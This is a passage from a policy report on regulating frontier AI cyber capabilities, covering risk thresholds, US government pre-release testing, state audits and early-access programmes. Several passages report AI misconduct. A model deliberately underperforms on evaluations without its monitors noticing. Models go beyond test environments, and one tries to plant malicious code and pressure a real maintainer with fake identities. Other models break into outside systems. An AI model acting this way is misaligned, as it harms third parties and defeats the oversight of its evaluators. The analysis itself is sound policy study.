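| New York's RAISE Act | The same size of harm, and a duty to publish a framework | The same choices |
| EU code of practice | A duty to state criteria for accepting systemic risk | The criteria themselves |

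OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the EU code. The framework sorts cyber ability into three tiers. To decide whether a risk is acceptable, OpenAI considers the scale and probability of harm, the strength of its safeguards and a safety margin. It promises not to deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but gives no number for those levels. An official could check whether OpenAI had followed the procedure, but would have no stated limit to compare the result with.

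The new document adopts the legal definition of catastrophic harm, which sets a much lower bar than OpenAI's own. An attack that caused $5 billion of damage and killed nobody would count as catastrophic under the law, but would be far below the hundreds of billions of dollars in the *Preparedness Framework*. The lower bar for harm did not make OpenAI's main limits on ability stricter, because the second and third tiers repeat the High and Critical thresholds almost word for word.

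Both definitions also miss crimes such as phishing, which do most of their damage through many small thefts. To limit this harm, a legislature would need to set a threshold for total yearly damage as well as one for a single incident.

There is still a reasonable case for laws that make companies follow their own policies. Legislators know less than developers about what the next model will do, and a badly chosen threshold could stay in law for years. Publishing the policies also lets outsiders compare companies and notice when one weakens a promise, which Stelling and colleagues found had already happened. They calculated that a company that adopted the best practice from each of the 12 frameworks would score 54 per cent, three times the median of 18 per cent. A regulator could therefore demand much more while asking only for measures that at least one company has tried.

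But publication doesn't give the public a say in setting the threshold. Under OpenAI's governance framework, its legal department oversees updates, and two boards review the important ones. The company then has 30 days to publish the changes and its reasons, so people who object would find out after the threshold had changed.

### A common minimum

Anterola and colleagues propose the same minimum threshold for every company, though each could choose a stricter one. They argue mainly that a company with a weak or untestable threshold pressures its competitors to match it. Google acknowledges part of this problem in its framework, where it states that its measures will protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

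The lowest level of the proposed minimum uses the AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated intrusion. Every model would have the same 100-million-token budget and the same tool-use software, and testers would fix the number of runs in advance. A model would reach this level if its rate of complete intrusions was distinguishable from zero. It would then need stronger safeguards, but the company could still release it.

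The fixed budget prevents a company from scoring zero by stopping the test early. Anterola and colleagues chose zero as the dividing line because no model had completed the simulation before 2026, and because they thought any other number, such as 5 per cent, would be harder to defend.

The rule is also meant to prevent one lucky run from deciding the result, so it requires the lower end of a standard confidence interval to be above zero. But the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once, so one lucky run can still decide the result. With 1 success in 10 runs, for example, the lower end is about 0.25 per cent.

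The number of runs then matters a lot. A model with a true success rate of 5 per cent has a 60 per cent chance of failing all 10 runs (0.95¹⁰ = 0.60), but only an 8 per cent chance of failing all 50. A stricter statistical rule could require the lower end of the interval to exceed 5 per cent, which would take 3 successes in 10. Mythos Preview would have met that rule in its first evaluation, with 3 successes, but GPT-5.5 would not have, with 2. The regulator would then have to defend the choice of 5 per cent, which the proposal was meant to avoid.

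Higher levels would cover more advanced abilities, with separate tests for finding flaws and for carrying out whole intrusions, because models don't improve at both equally fast. In one candidate test, models must demonstrate attacks on 1,507 real software flaws. The best success rate was about 20 per cent when the proposal appeared in July. Some AI systems had already found flaws on their own, including TitanCA, which had found 203 confirmed, previously unknown flaws in open-source software.

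No public body currently has the power to enforce such a minimum across companies. Anterola and colleagues suggest that the EU code or a successor to SB 53 could provide a way to enforce one. An enforcer would also need to check safeguards inside companies, because the simulation measures only what the model can do.

### Objections to a fixed test

One objection to the proposal is that its harm estimates are too uncertain. Anterola and colleagues reply that the lowest level doesn't depend on them, because the move from no complete intrusions to some is important in itself. That protects the test from errors in the dollar figures but weakens its link to harm. A first success in an undefended simulation shows that models have become more capable, but without a harm estimate, it can't show that society should demand stronger safeguards at that point.

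A company could also game the test by training its model to do badly on it, so that the score stays below the threshold. Public tests can produce the opposite error. The tasks or their solutions may appear in a model's training data, and training on the answers would make the model look more dangerous than it is. OpenAI had this worry after Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, and built a new version of the test from 20 more recent flaws.

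A model might also hold back during a test. When OpenAI's researchers instructed Astra to underperform in evaluations, it was able to do so without the company's monitors catching it. A low score is weaker evidence of safety if a model can produce one deliberately, though this result doesn't show that Astra would underperform without being told to. Keeping the tasks secret would make it harder to prepare a model for them, but it would also stop the public from checking the test. The classified threshold that the National Security Agency sets for covered frontier models has this drawback.

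The most serious practical problem is that tests quickly go out of date, as the AI Security Institute's simulations have shown this year. A minimum threshold that nearly every leading model crosses can still trigger basic safeguards for all of them, but it can't distinguish the models that need more.

A limit on harm would last longer than a limit on test scores. A rule that allowed no more than a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack would mean much the same in 2030 as it does now, even if models could easily pass every current test by then. A legislature could put such a limit into law and let a technical body replace the tests every few months. That body would have to show that a model scoring below its test threshold also stays within the legal limit, and nobody can yet estimate harm well enough to do that.

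## Government testing before release and independent audits

Several public bodies test AI models before release, although no law sets a limit on harm for them to test against. In the United States, President Trump has given a central part of this work to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be at cyber tasks to qualify for early government review. Civilian institutes in the United States and Britain also run their own tests. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire outside auditors, but neither these auditors nor the government testers can stop a release.

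### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. In its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, he gave several agencies 60 days to set up classified tests of cyber capability and a voluntary framework for working with developers. A review would go roughly like this:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on counts as a covered frontier model.
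2. Officials test the model and compare the results with a threshold. The NSA's director sets the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the civilian cyber defence agency CISA and, where appropriate, other military officials.
3. If the model is over the threshold, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners that will get the model next.
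5. The developer releases the model to those partners, and later perhaps to everyone.

The agencies had to consult the Commerce Department about how to design this process. But the department is not listed among those the NSA's director consults about the threshold, even though it runs the government's main civilian testing body.

Many journalists misreported the third step. An Associated Press story in Newsday (2026), for example, described a review of up to a month before "public release". In the order, the 30 days come before the date when developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", which can be much earlier. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 December. Under the order, the government could have the model from 1 September. If the 30 days ran up to public release, officials would first see it on 1 November,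 a month after the trusted partners started using it.

The word "other" implies that the government is a trusted partner too, and the government gets the model first. That lends some support to Ball's objection that spy agencies benefit from unrepaired flaws. For up to 30 days, the NSA could have a model that finds such flaws while the companies that would fix them don't have it. The order calls for rules on how officials may use a model, and these could forbid the NSA from using it to find flaws and keep them secret. But the White House hasn't published any rules, so outsiders can't check whether they do.

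The order also told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to form a clearinghouse with companies to find and confirm flaws and distribute patches. It told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer can therefore skip the review, or take part and then release a model that officials consider dangerous. The order also creates no right enforceable in court, so a hospital couldn't use it to sue the agencies for failing to test a model.

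A voluntary scheme can still become hard to refuse. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warns that such schemes tend to become standards that everyone expects companies to meet, and that developers who stay out may face informal pressure. The government also has stronger powers outside the order, such as the export controls it used against Anthropic later in June.

### How 90 days became 30

PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that an earlier draft of the order, which Politico published on 22 May, allowed a much longer review of up to 90 days. Some industry officials wanted only 14 days. Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026). He reportedly did so after David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, raised concerns. Newsday reported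 that Trump himself worried such a policy could weaken America's technological lead.

Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) presents the shorter review as a concession to companies. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR Group and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought it was only a minor win. The government would still set the standard for a covered model and help choose who received it early, and companies still feared that the voluntary system would become mandatory.

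The argument for a short review rests on security as well as commercial interests, because the trusted partners can't use the model to repair software until they receive it. If downloadable rivals trail the best closed models by about six months, a 90-day review would use up half of the defenders' head start, a 30-day review a sixth, and a 14-day review about a twelfth.

One test run may take only hours, but testers need many runs to measure a success rate, and the developer needs time to fix the problems they find. The choice between 14, 30 and 90 days seems to have come from bargaining rather than an estimate of how long this work takes.

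### The unpublished framework

A White House official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* that the agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. A few days later, officials went through the final version with these and other large companies, including Meta and Nvidia. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

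Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended or heard about these briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop*, a covered frontier model must be closed, meaning the company keeps the weights to itself. It must also be state of the art and pose a risk to national security, but the framework doesn't clearly define either condition. The NSA's classified threshold may be more precise, but a company that hasn't seen it can't tell in advance whether its next model will be covered.

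The framework excludes open models, the kind of release that Anterola and colleagues expect to do the most harm.

There is a practical reason for this, since a review can't undo the release of weights that people have already downloaded. Chinese developers such as Moonshot, which makes Kimi, would also have little reason to give an unreleased model to an American spy agency. But neither reason applies to an American company about to publish its weights for the first time, when a warning would be especially valuable. Nolan found that companies working with open weights didn't know whether they could submit their models. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have the government's approval.

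Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. An earlier version might behave quite differently from the one customers get. But a company with a finished model and a launch date has more to lose from a bad result and less time to fix the problem.

A late review can also miss dangers inside the company. OpenAI's model had not been released when it broke into Hugging Face's systems, so a review shortly before release would have come too late. The framework may partly address this by requiring that, during the review, the model stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it and limited access for "employees". Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the rule would restrict internal use for up to 30 days, but not during the months of development before the review.

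Various officials would carry out the review instead of a single office. This could stop one agency from judging a model only by its own interests, but it could also make it hard to tell who was responsible if the reviewers missed something.

### Secrecy and the demand for publication

The administration has a good reason to keep the tests secret, since that makes them harder to game. Publishing the threshold might also show foreign hackers which abilities American officials worry about most. But neither reason applies to the rest of the framework, such as who reviews a model and what they may do with it.

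The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. When Axios asked about the unclassified material, a White House official said its unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The official gave no example of harm that publication would cause. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* also reports that the order doesn't require publication and that the White House declined to comment. American allies outside the process don't know how it works.

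On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations wrote to Trump asking for the framework. The signatories disagree about much else. They included the conservative Americans for Prosperity, the liberal Center for American Progress and the R Street Institute, which generally favours light regulation. The letter accepts that the government may need to withhold some parts for national security, but makes three arguments for publishing the rest:

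- **Accountability:** The government would see the most powerful models first and might be able to restrict public access to them, so the public should know the rules it follows.
- **Competition:** If only the largest companies know the rules, they can prepare for them and influence them, while smaller companies and open-model developers can't.
- **Legislation:** Congress is working on its own AI rules and needs to see the ones the administration already uses.

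Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute argues that if the benchmarks and results are both secret, outsiders can't tell whether the tests measure anything relevant to public safety.

Nolan also quotes two critics who want different remedies. Adam Thierer of R Street calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and fears it will become arbitrary and burdensome. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, is a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight of the strongest models in a civilian framework. She wants a civilian agency to do this work so that people can see and question it.

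The White House could publish a good deal without revealing any test questions. It could name the offices that take part and describe the rules on using a model to look for flaws and the steps that follow a worrying result. It could also report how many models it had reviewed and how many developers had made changes afterwards. Outsiders would still be unable to check a particular result, so an independent reviewer with security clearance would have to do so.

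### Civilian testing in the United States and Britain

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the small testing body in the Commerce Department, was testing unreleased models before Trump signed his order. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none, so its staff can measure the full danger. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings.

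The British AI Security Institute gets similar access. It can switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and it tests some models before release. It also publishes much more than the NSA plans to. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains the institute's methods and gives results for models released between 2022 and October 2025.

| | NSA-led review | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
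|---|---|---|---|
| How it gets a model | The developer volunteers it | Agreement with the developer | Cooperation with the developer |
| When it tests | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Before and after release | Before and after release |
| What it can do about a danger | The order specifies no action | Tell the developer and other agencies, and encourage changes | Tell the developer and warn the public |
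| What the public sees | The order, but not the tests, threshold or framework | The existence and number of tests, but not every result | Methods and many results |

A tester that can't block a model can still have some influence by publishing its results, because customers and legislators can react to a bad one. But they may learn of it too late. On 28 September, the AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI had released Astra broadly 25 days earlier. A hospital that had already built Astra into its systems would have done so without this warning.

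Cooperation also makes testers dependent on the companies they test. If a developer can withdraw access after an embarrassing report, the tester has a reason to soften the next one. This doesn't show that CAISI or the British institute has softened a report, but a legal right of access would remove the pressure. That right would suit a civilian tester better than the NSA because, as Ropes & Gray point out, a foreign developer might reasonably refuse to give its best model to an American intelligence agency.

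### A test that reached real people

Testing a model without its safeguards can itself endanger people. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute had seven models try to break into simulated networks in 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, the models went beyond the simulation and acted against real people and organisations on the internet, according to the institute's *Incident Report* (2026). In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

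The institute counted 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The 17 came from 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about one in five. That rate isn't a good estimate of how often the model would behave this way elsewhere, because the institute had switched off the model's cyber filters and the runs weren't fully independent. One agent left material online that later agents found and used.

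The institute's own choices contributed to the incident. It had left the internet connection open so that the models could download tools. It hadn't told the models to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs faulty instructions made the task appear to have no permitted solution. The unauthorised activity started on 25 July, but the institute wasn't monitoring the tests with a system designed to catch it. The security team noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within about an hour.

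This was partly a failure in deciding what risk to accept. The institute writes that it had considered open internet access acceptable with earlier models but did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The maintainer bore some of the risk but had no say in accepting it. Critics would object if an AI developer did this, and the objection applies equally to a public tester.

The institute has since tightened its controls on internet access and is adding monitoring that can block an action during a test. It has also searched about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It plans an outside review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, but they have not yet agreed on what it will cover. An outside review is better than none, though an investigator the institute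 did not appoint would be more independent.

Private testers have made similar mistakes. Nolan reports that a configuration error by Irregular, the company that evaluated GPT-6 Astra, gave a Meta model unintended internet access during a security test. The model broke into another company's systems and made unauthorised changes. In Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Bruce Schneier criticises the AI companies more harshly than the independent evaluators, but he thinks everyone who does this work must understand that the models are "relentlessly proactive".

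At least three checks would help. Any test that combines internet access with disabled safeguards could require approval from someone outside the testing team. Testers could have a duty to report incidents promptly, including to the people affected. An independent body could inspect the testers' security periodically. These checks matter even more for classified testing, since a spy agency might never tell the public about a similar accident.

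### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Testers find out what a model can do, whereas an auditor usually checks whether a company followed its rules. Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of this kind (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires companies that train very large models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028. The auditor can see any material that is reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but the company may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work at its offices.

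The company chooses and pays its auditor. The act forbids the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These rules stop a company from paying extra for a clean report, but it can still hire a different auditor the next year.

As an invented example, suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from one developer and hopes to keep the work for four more years. If a harsh report raised the chance of losing all of that work from 10 to 60 per cent, it would cost the auditor $4 million on average:

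(0.60 − 0.10) × 4 × $2 million = $4 million

A state agency could choose the auditor instead. Illinois already plans to charge large developers for the cost of administering the law, and legislators could add the auditor's fee to that charge. Developers would still pay, but they couldn't pick a lenient auditor. But the agency might choose badly, because few people are qualified. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that ordinary auditors may not understand AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence from the developers.

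The audit also checks only whether a company has met the law's requirements, which include publishing a safety framework and following it. If the framework allowed release whenever safeguards stopped 80 per cent of misuse, and tests showed that they stopped 81 per cent, the auditor could report full compliance. The company would still decide whether 81 per cent was enough.

Ordinary hacking with an AI model's help may fall outside the risks the framework has to cover. The Illinois definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack by a model acting without "meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An attack on hospitals by a criminal gang that closely directed a model might not meet that description, however much damage it did. A company could choose to cover such attacks, but the audit wouldn't require it to.

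### The White House Accord

The federal government has taken a voluntary approach to audits. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary pledge on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Trump has called it "morally binding".

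The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

| What each company promised | By when |
|---|---|
| A team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
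| A public plan, with dates, for technical controls on its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Basic in-house standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (a goal, not a firm promise) | 31 January 2027 |

The dates leave the auditor little time to inform the first board review. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, then finish its standards and hold the committee meeting on 31 January, which would give the auditor no finished standards to check before the meeting. The auditor also has no deadline for finishing, so the first review could be based entirely on what the company's own staff told the board.

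The task force hasn't said in these commitments what the auditor must measure or whether the public will see the findings. Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, quotes a White House statement that the controls should ensure models don't access "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Checking for this would be useful after the summer's incidents, but a model could pass and still help a criminal who asked it to hack a bank.

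The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force, so intelligence officials have a leading role in this scheme too. The task force also plans a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches and other problems. It did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting in October. The administration was considering whether to give the Accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

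A binding federal rule could also affect how companies comply with Illinois law, which lets them follow a federal standard that the state has recognised as equivalent. That standard would need to require independent audits at least roughly as strict as those in Illinois, so the voluntary Accord probably wouldn't qualify.

### What happens after a bad finding

The Illinois law requires an auditor to describe any serious departure from the rules, and the auditor may also recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. It may remove trade secrets and material that could harm security, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can. Officials who ask for the report are entitled only to a version with the permitted redactions.

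The act does not automatically stop any release, but the state's attorney general can sue a company that has broken its own framework for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company at the $500 million revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the largest first fine would be less than a day's revenue. Only the attorney general can sue under the act, so a hospital that criminals attacked using the company's model could not sue.

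Under the Accord, the board committee would review compliance, but the published commitments contain no penalty and no duty to delay a release. An independent committee might well take a bad report seriously, though it still answers to the company, whose interests can differ from those of people outside it.

Legislators could decide in advance what should happen after a serious finding. For example, if an auditor found that a company had skipped a required safeguard test, the company might have to complete the test before releasing its next model. The law would have to give someone power over releases, which neither Illinois nor the executive order does. The company should have a quick way to challenge the finding, since an incompetent auditor could otherwise keep a useful defensive tool from hospitals for months.

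## Choosing who gets early access and who is told of a danger first

A company that thinks a model is too dangerous to release to everyone can still give it to selected defenders. Anthropic and OpenAI both did this in 2026. Whoever selects the defenders also decides who stays exposed to attack. Suppose two companies make record systems for hospitals, and both use the same faulty code. If only the first company gets the model, it finds the flaw and publishes a fix. Attackers can study the fix, guess that other products have the same flaw, and break into hospitals that use the second company's system. Those hospitals might have been safer if neither company had received the model.

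### How Project Glasswing grew

Anthropic chose the first members of its programme itself. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received the model Mythos Preview. Many partners had been using it for several weeks before the public first heard of the programme on 7 April.

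Anthropic expected members to search their own software and open-source programs for flaws, and to stage attacks on their own systems. It asked them to share what they learned with each other as far as they could. In return, it offered up to $100 million of free use, or roughly $2 million per organisation on average. After that, members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to run such work.

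The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to admit more organisations to Project Glasswing that spring, but on 2 June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members, bringing the total to roughly 200. The company said it had worked closely with the US government for several weeks beforehand, but it didn't explain how they had resolved the disagreement.

The new members came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare organisations. Anthropic looked for organisations whose software would cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which the announcement didn't describe.

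There is a good argument for choosing members this way. If a company that makes pump controllers supplies 2,000 water utilities, giving it the model could protect all of them. The company can also fix the flaws it finds. The first partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said that checking, reporting and fixing flaws had become the bottleneck, so a member that could only find more would mostly add to the backlog.

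But a utility with 40,000 customers could never qualify on its own. The controller company can't fix a weak password at the utility or separate the utility's pumps from its office computers. Anthropic itself wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if only 100,000 did, the 200 members would be 0.2 per cent of them.

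Anthropic has since begun to rely less on invitations and more on applications. In October it opened a larger Cyber Verification Program with three tiers of access, and moved the Glasswing members into the Specialized Access tier.

### OpenAI's vetted defenders

OpenAI started with identity checks in February, when it introduced Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals who proved who they were met fewer refusals when they asked for help with security work, and a limited set of organisations could use more permissive models. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide for software developers, describes separate routes for individuals, businesses and specialist researchers.

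| | Project Glasswing (June) | OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How defenders get in | Anthropic selects organisations and checks their security | Individuals verify their identity, businesses ask their OpenAI representative, and specialists seek an invitation | Security teams apply for one of three tiers |
| What they get | Mythos Preview | Fewer refusals, or special cyber models at the highest levels | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks |
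| Who may miss out | Organisations that Anthropic considers less critical | People who can't prove their identity, and specialists without an invitation | Teams that fail the check, and anyone on a free plan |

Identity checks can admit far more people than hand-picking, but they confirm only who someone is. A criminal with a clean record and a real passport could pass, while a skilled volunteer who works under a pseudonym might not.

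OpenAI has kept its most permissive models for narrower groups. In May, it limited an early version of GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders of critical infrastructure, and in August it offered GPT-5.6-Cyber to vetted defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been meeting high refusal rates from leading models. Membership in an access program gives a defender only part of the access it needs if the model still refuses half of its legitimate requests.

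Some researchers lost access altogether that month. SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns* relays a TechCrunch report that five of them believed OpenAI had revoked their membership. OpenAI blamed a technical error and told one of them that the problem was "on our end". Five cases are weak evidence that OpenAI was deliberately tightening access. But someone investigating a dangerous flaw needs a quick way to regain access, whether the company removed it on purpose or by accident.

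These choices also affect competition between security companies. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were among the first Glasswing partners, so they could use Mythos Preview before smaller rivals could. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the two developers as a new centre of power in the industry. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin had told reporters in April that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Picking winners and losers is hard to avoid while only some of the companies that want the best model can use it.

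### The costs of a wrong answer

A company can make two mistakes with an applicant. It can admit someone who attacks others or lets an attacker use the account, or it can shut out an honest defender. Let p be the probability that an applicant is dangerous in this way, L the damage a dangerous applicant would do with the model, and D the damage an honest one would prevent. Admitting the applicant reduces expected harm if:

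(1 − p) × D > p × L

This is the same as saying that p must be below D ÷ (D + L).

Suppose a small water utility could use the model to prevent $200,000 of damage, and an attacker could use it to cause $50 million of damage. The company should admit the utility only if the chance that it is dangerous is below about 0.4 per cent. A large software maker that could prevent $50 million of damage would qualify if that chance were below 50 per cent. The formula therefore favours large organisations even when their security is no better.

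The acceptable risk rises as other models catch up. If attackers could download a model nearly as good, giving an attacker access to the restricted model might add only $5 million of damage instead of $50 million. The utility would then qualify at any risk below about 3.8 per cent. A company can also reduce L by letting the utility test only systems the utility has proved it owns.

Nobody knows very well how effective vetting is, so Anterola and colleagues had to guess. Even an honest member can be dangerous if someone steals an employee's password. Outsiders reportedly gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview, so a company has to monitor how members use a model as well as check who they are.

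Even a good check turns away many honest people when attackers are rare. Suppose 10,000 small utilities and other defenders apply, and 50 of the applicants are attackers. The check catches 90 per cent of the attackers but wrongly refuses 5 per cent of the honest applicants:

- Attackers refused: 45
- Attackers admitted: 5
- Honest applicants refused: about 498

About 92 per cent of the people refused would therefore be honest. The check would still be worthwhile in this example, because it would reduce the share of attackers among the applicants admitted from 0.5 per cent, which is above the 0.4 per cent limit, to about 0.05 per cent.

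If someone with early access carried out an attack, it would probably make the news, and people would blame the company that gave them access. If the company refused access to a utility and criminals later used a flaw that the model would have found, few people would connect the attack to the refusal. A company that worries about its reputation therefore has a reason to refuse too many applicants, particularly small ones that bring in little revenue.

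Delaying a decision on early access can harm an organisation as much as refusing it. In August, more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). A hospital with six months to prepare would lose half of that time if it waited three months for a decision.

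Small defenders may also need money and staff. StateScoop reports that Anthropic has offered up to $15 million of credits to American state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and that California and Texas have joined. If 1,000 of these governments shared the credits equally, each would get at most $15,000. A town could use its share to find flaws, but not to pay an engineer to repair them. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes another $35 million of credits for groups that help volunteer maintainers. Anthropic's grants cover patching as well as scanning.

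### Who controlled access in June

Within one month, the United States had three ways of choosing who could use a restricted model. On 2 June, Anthropic selected the new Glasswing members after talking to the government. On the same day, Trump's executive order set out a voluntary process in which a developer and the government would jointly choose trusted partners. On 26 June, OpenAI said only customers the administration approved could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Hours later, Anthropic announced that the government would let a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5, which a federal directive had taken offline two weeks earlier.

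OpenAI ran the GPT-5.6 Sol service, but officials decided which customers it could serve. A hospital that couldn't get the model would therefore have had trouble finding out whom to ask. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reports that OpenAI accepted the arrangement as temporary but did not want it to become "the long-term default".

Some government agencies also had to wait for access. CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, got full access to Mythos only in June, although the NSA had reportedly started using it earlier. The NSA, which gathers intelligence, could therefore learn what the model could do before CISA, which would have to warn the public. Other agencies said they had no clear guidance from the White House.

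Foreign defenders depended on both Anthropic and the American government for access. The June expansion reached beyond the United States. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received access. But about ten days later the directive cut off foreign nationals, so a power company in Poland, for example, could meet all of Anthropic's requirements and still lose the model.

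An allied government could ask for a written promise to warn it before any such cut-off, so its hospitals and utilities could at least finish urgent repairs. It could also keep a second model ready, such as the downloadable Kimi K3.1 Pro, which American officials can't withdraw. A European utility might hesitate to give a Chinese model access to its network, but the utility could reduce the risk by running the model on its own isolated computers.

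### Telling governments before the public

Developers face a similar choice when a model finds a danger that affects almost everyone. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and lets computers verify each other's identity. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They did not name any algorithms, and they are keeping their methods and the exact discovery dates secret.

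The public learned of the discoveries in pieces:

- **30 November:** Anthropic published a theoretical attack on *post-quantum* cryptography, the newer algorithms that experts designed to withstand future quantum computers. Outside cryptographers found it interesting but no danger to systems in use.
- **2 December:** The NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting some current systems. Eight technology companies supported the advice.
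- **3 December:** Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed that the private discovery was real and had nothing to do with Anthropic's published attack.
- **5 December:** Anthropic and OpenAI said they had made the discoveries.

Many people confused the published attack with the secret one. The NSA and two other government offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat", yet the NSA also urged immediate action. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the danger, while Bitcoin plunged and the shares of security companies soared. The missing details left room for "increasingly dire speculation", according to *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026). The companies and the government still haven't said whether the weaknesses break an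 algorithm or only undermine some of the assumptions behind it.

There is a strong case for telling a government first, because it can protect military and emergency systems before attackers know where to look and check the finding against secret intelligence. Publishing the method would help any attacker with enough computing power. Anthropic was more open in July, when no working systems were at risk. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher.

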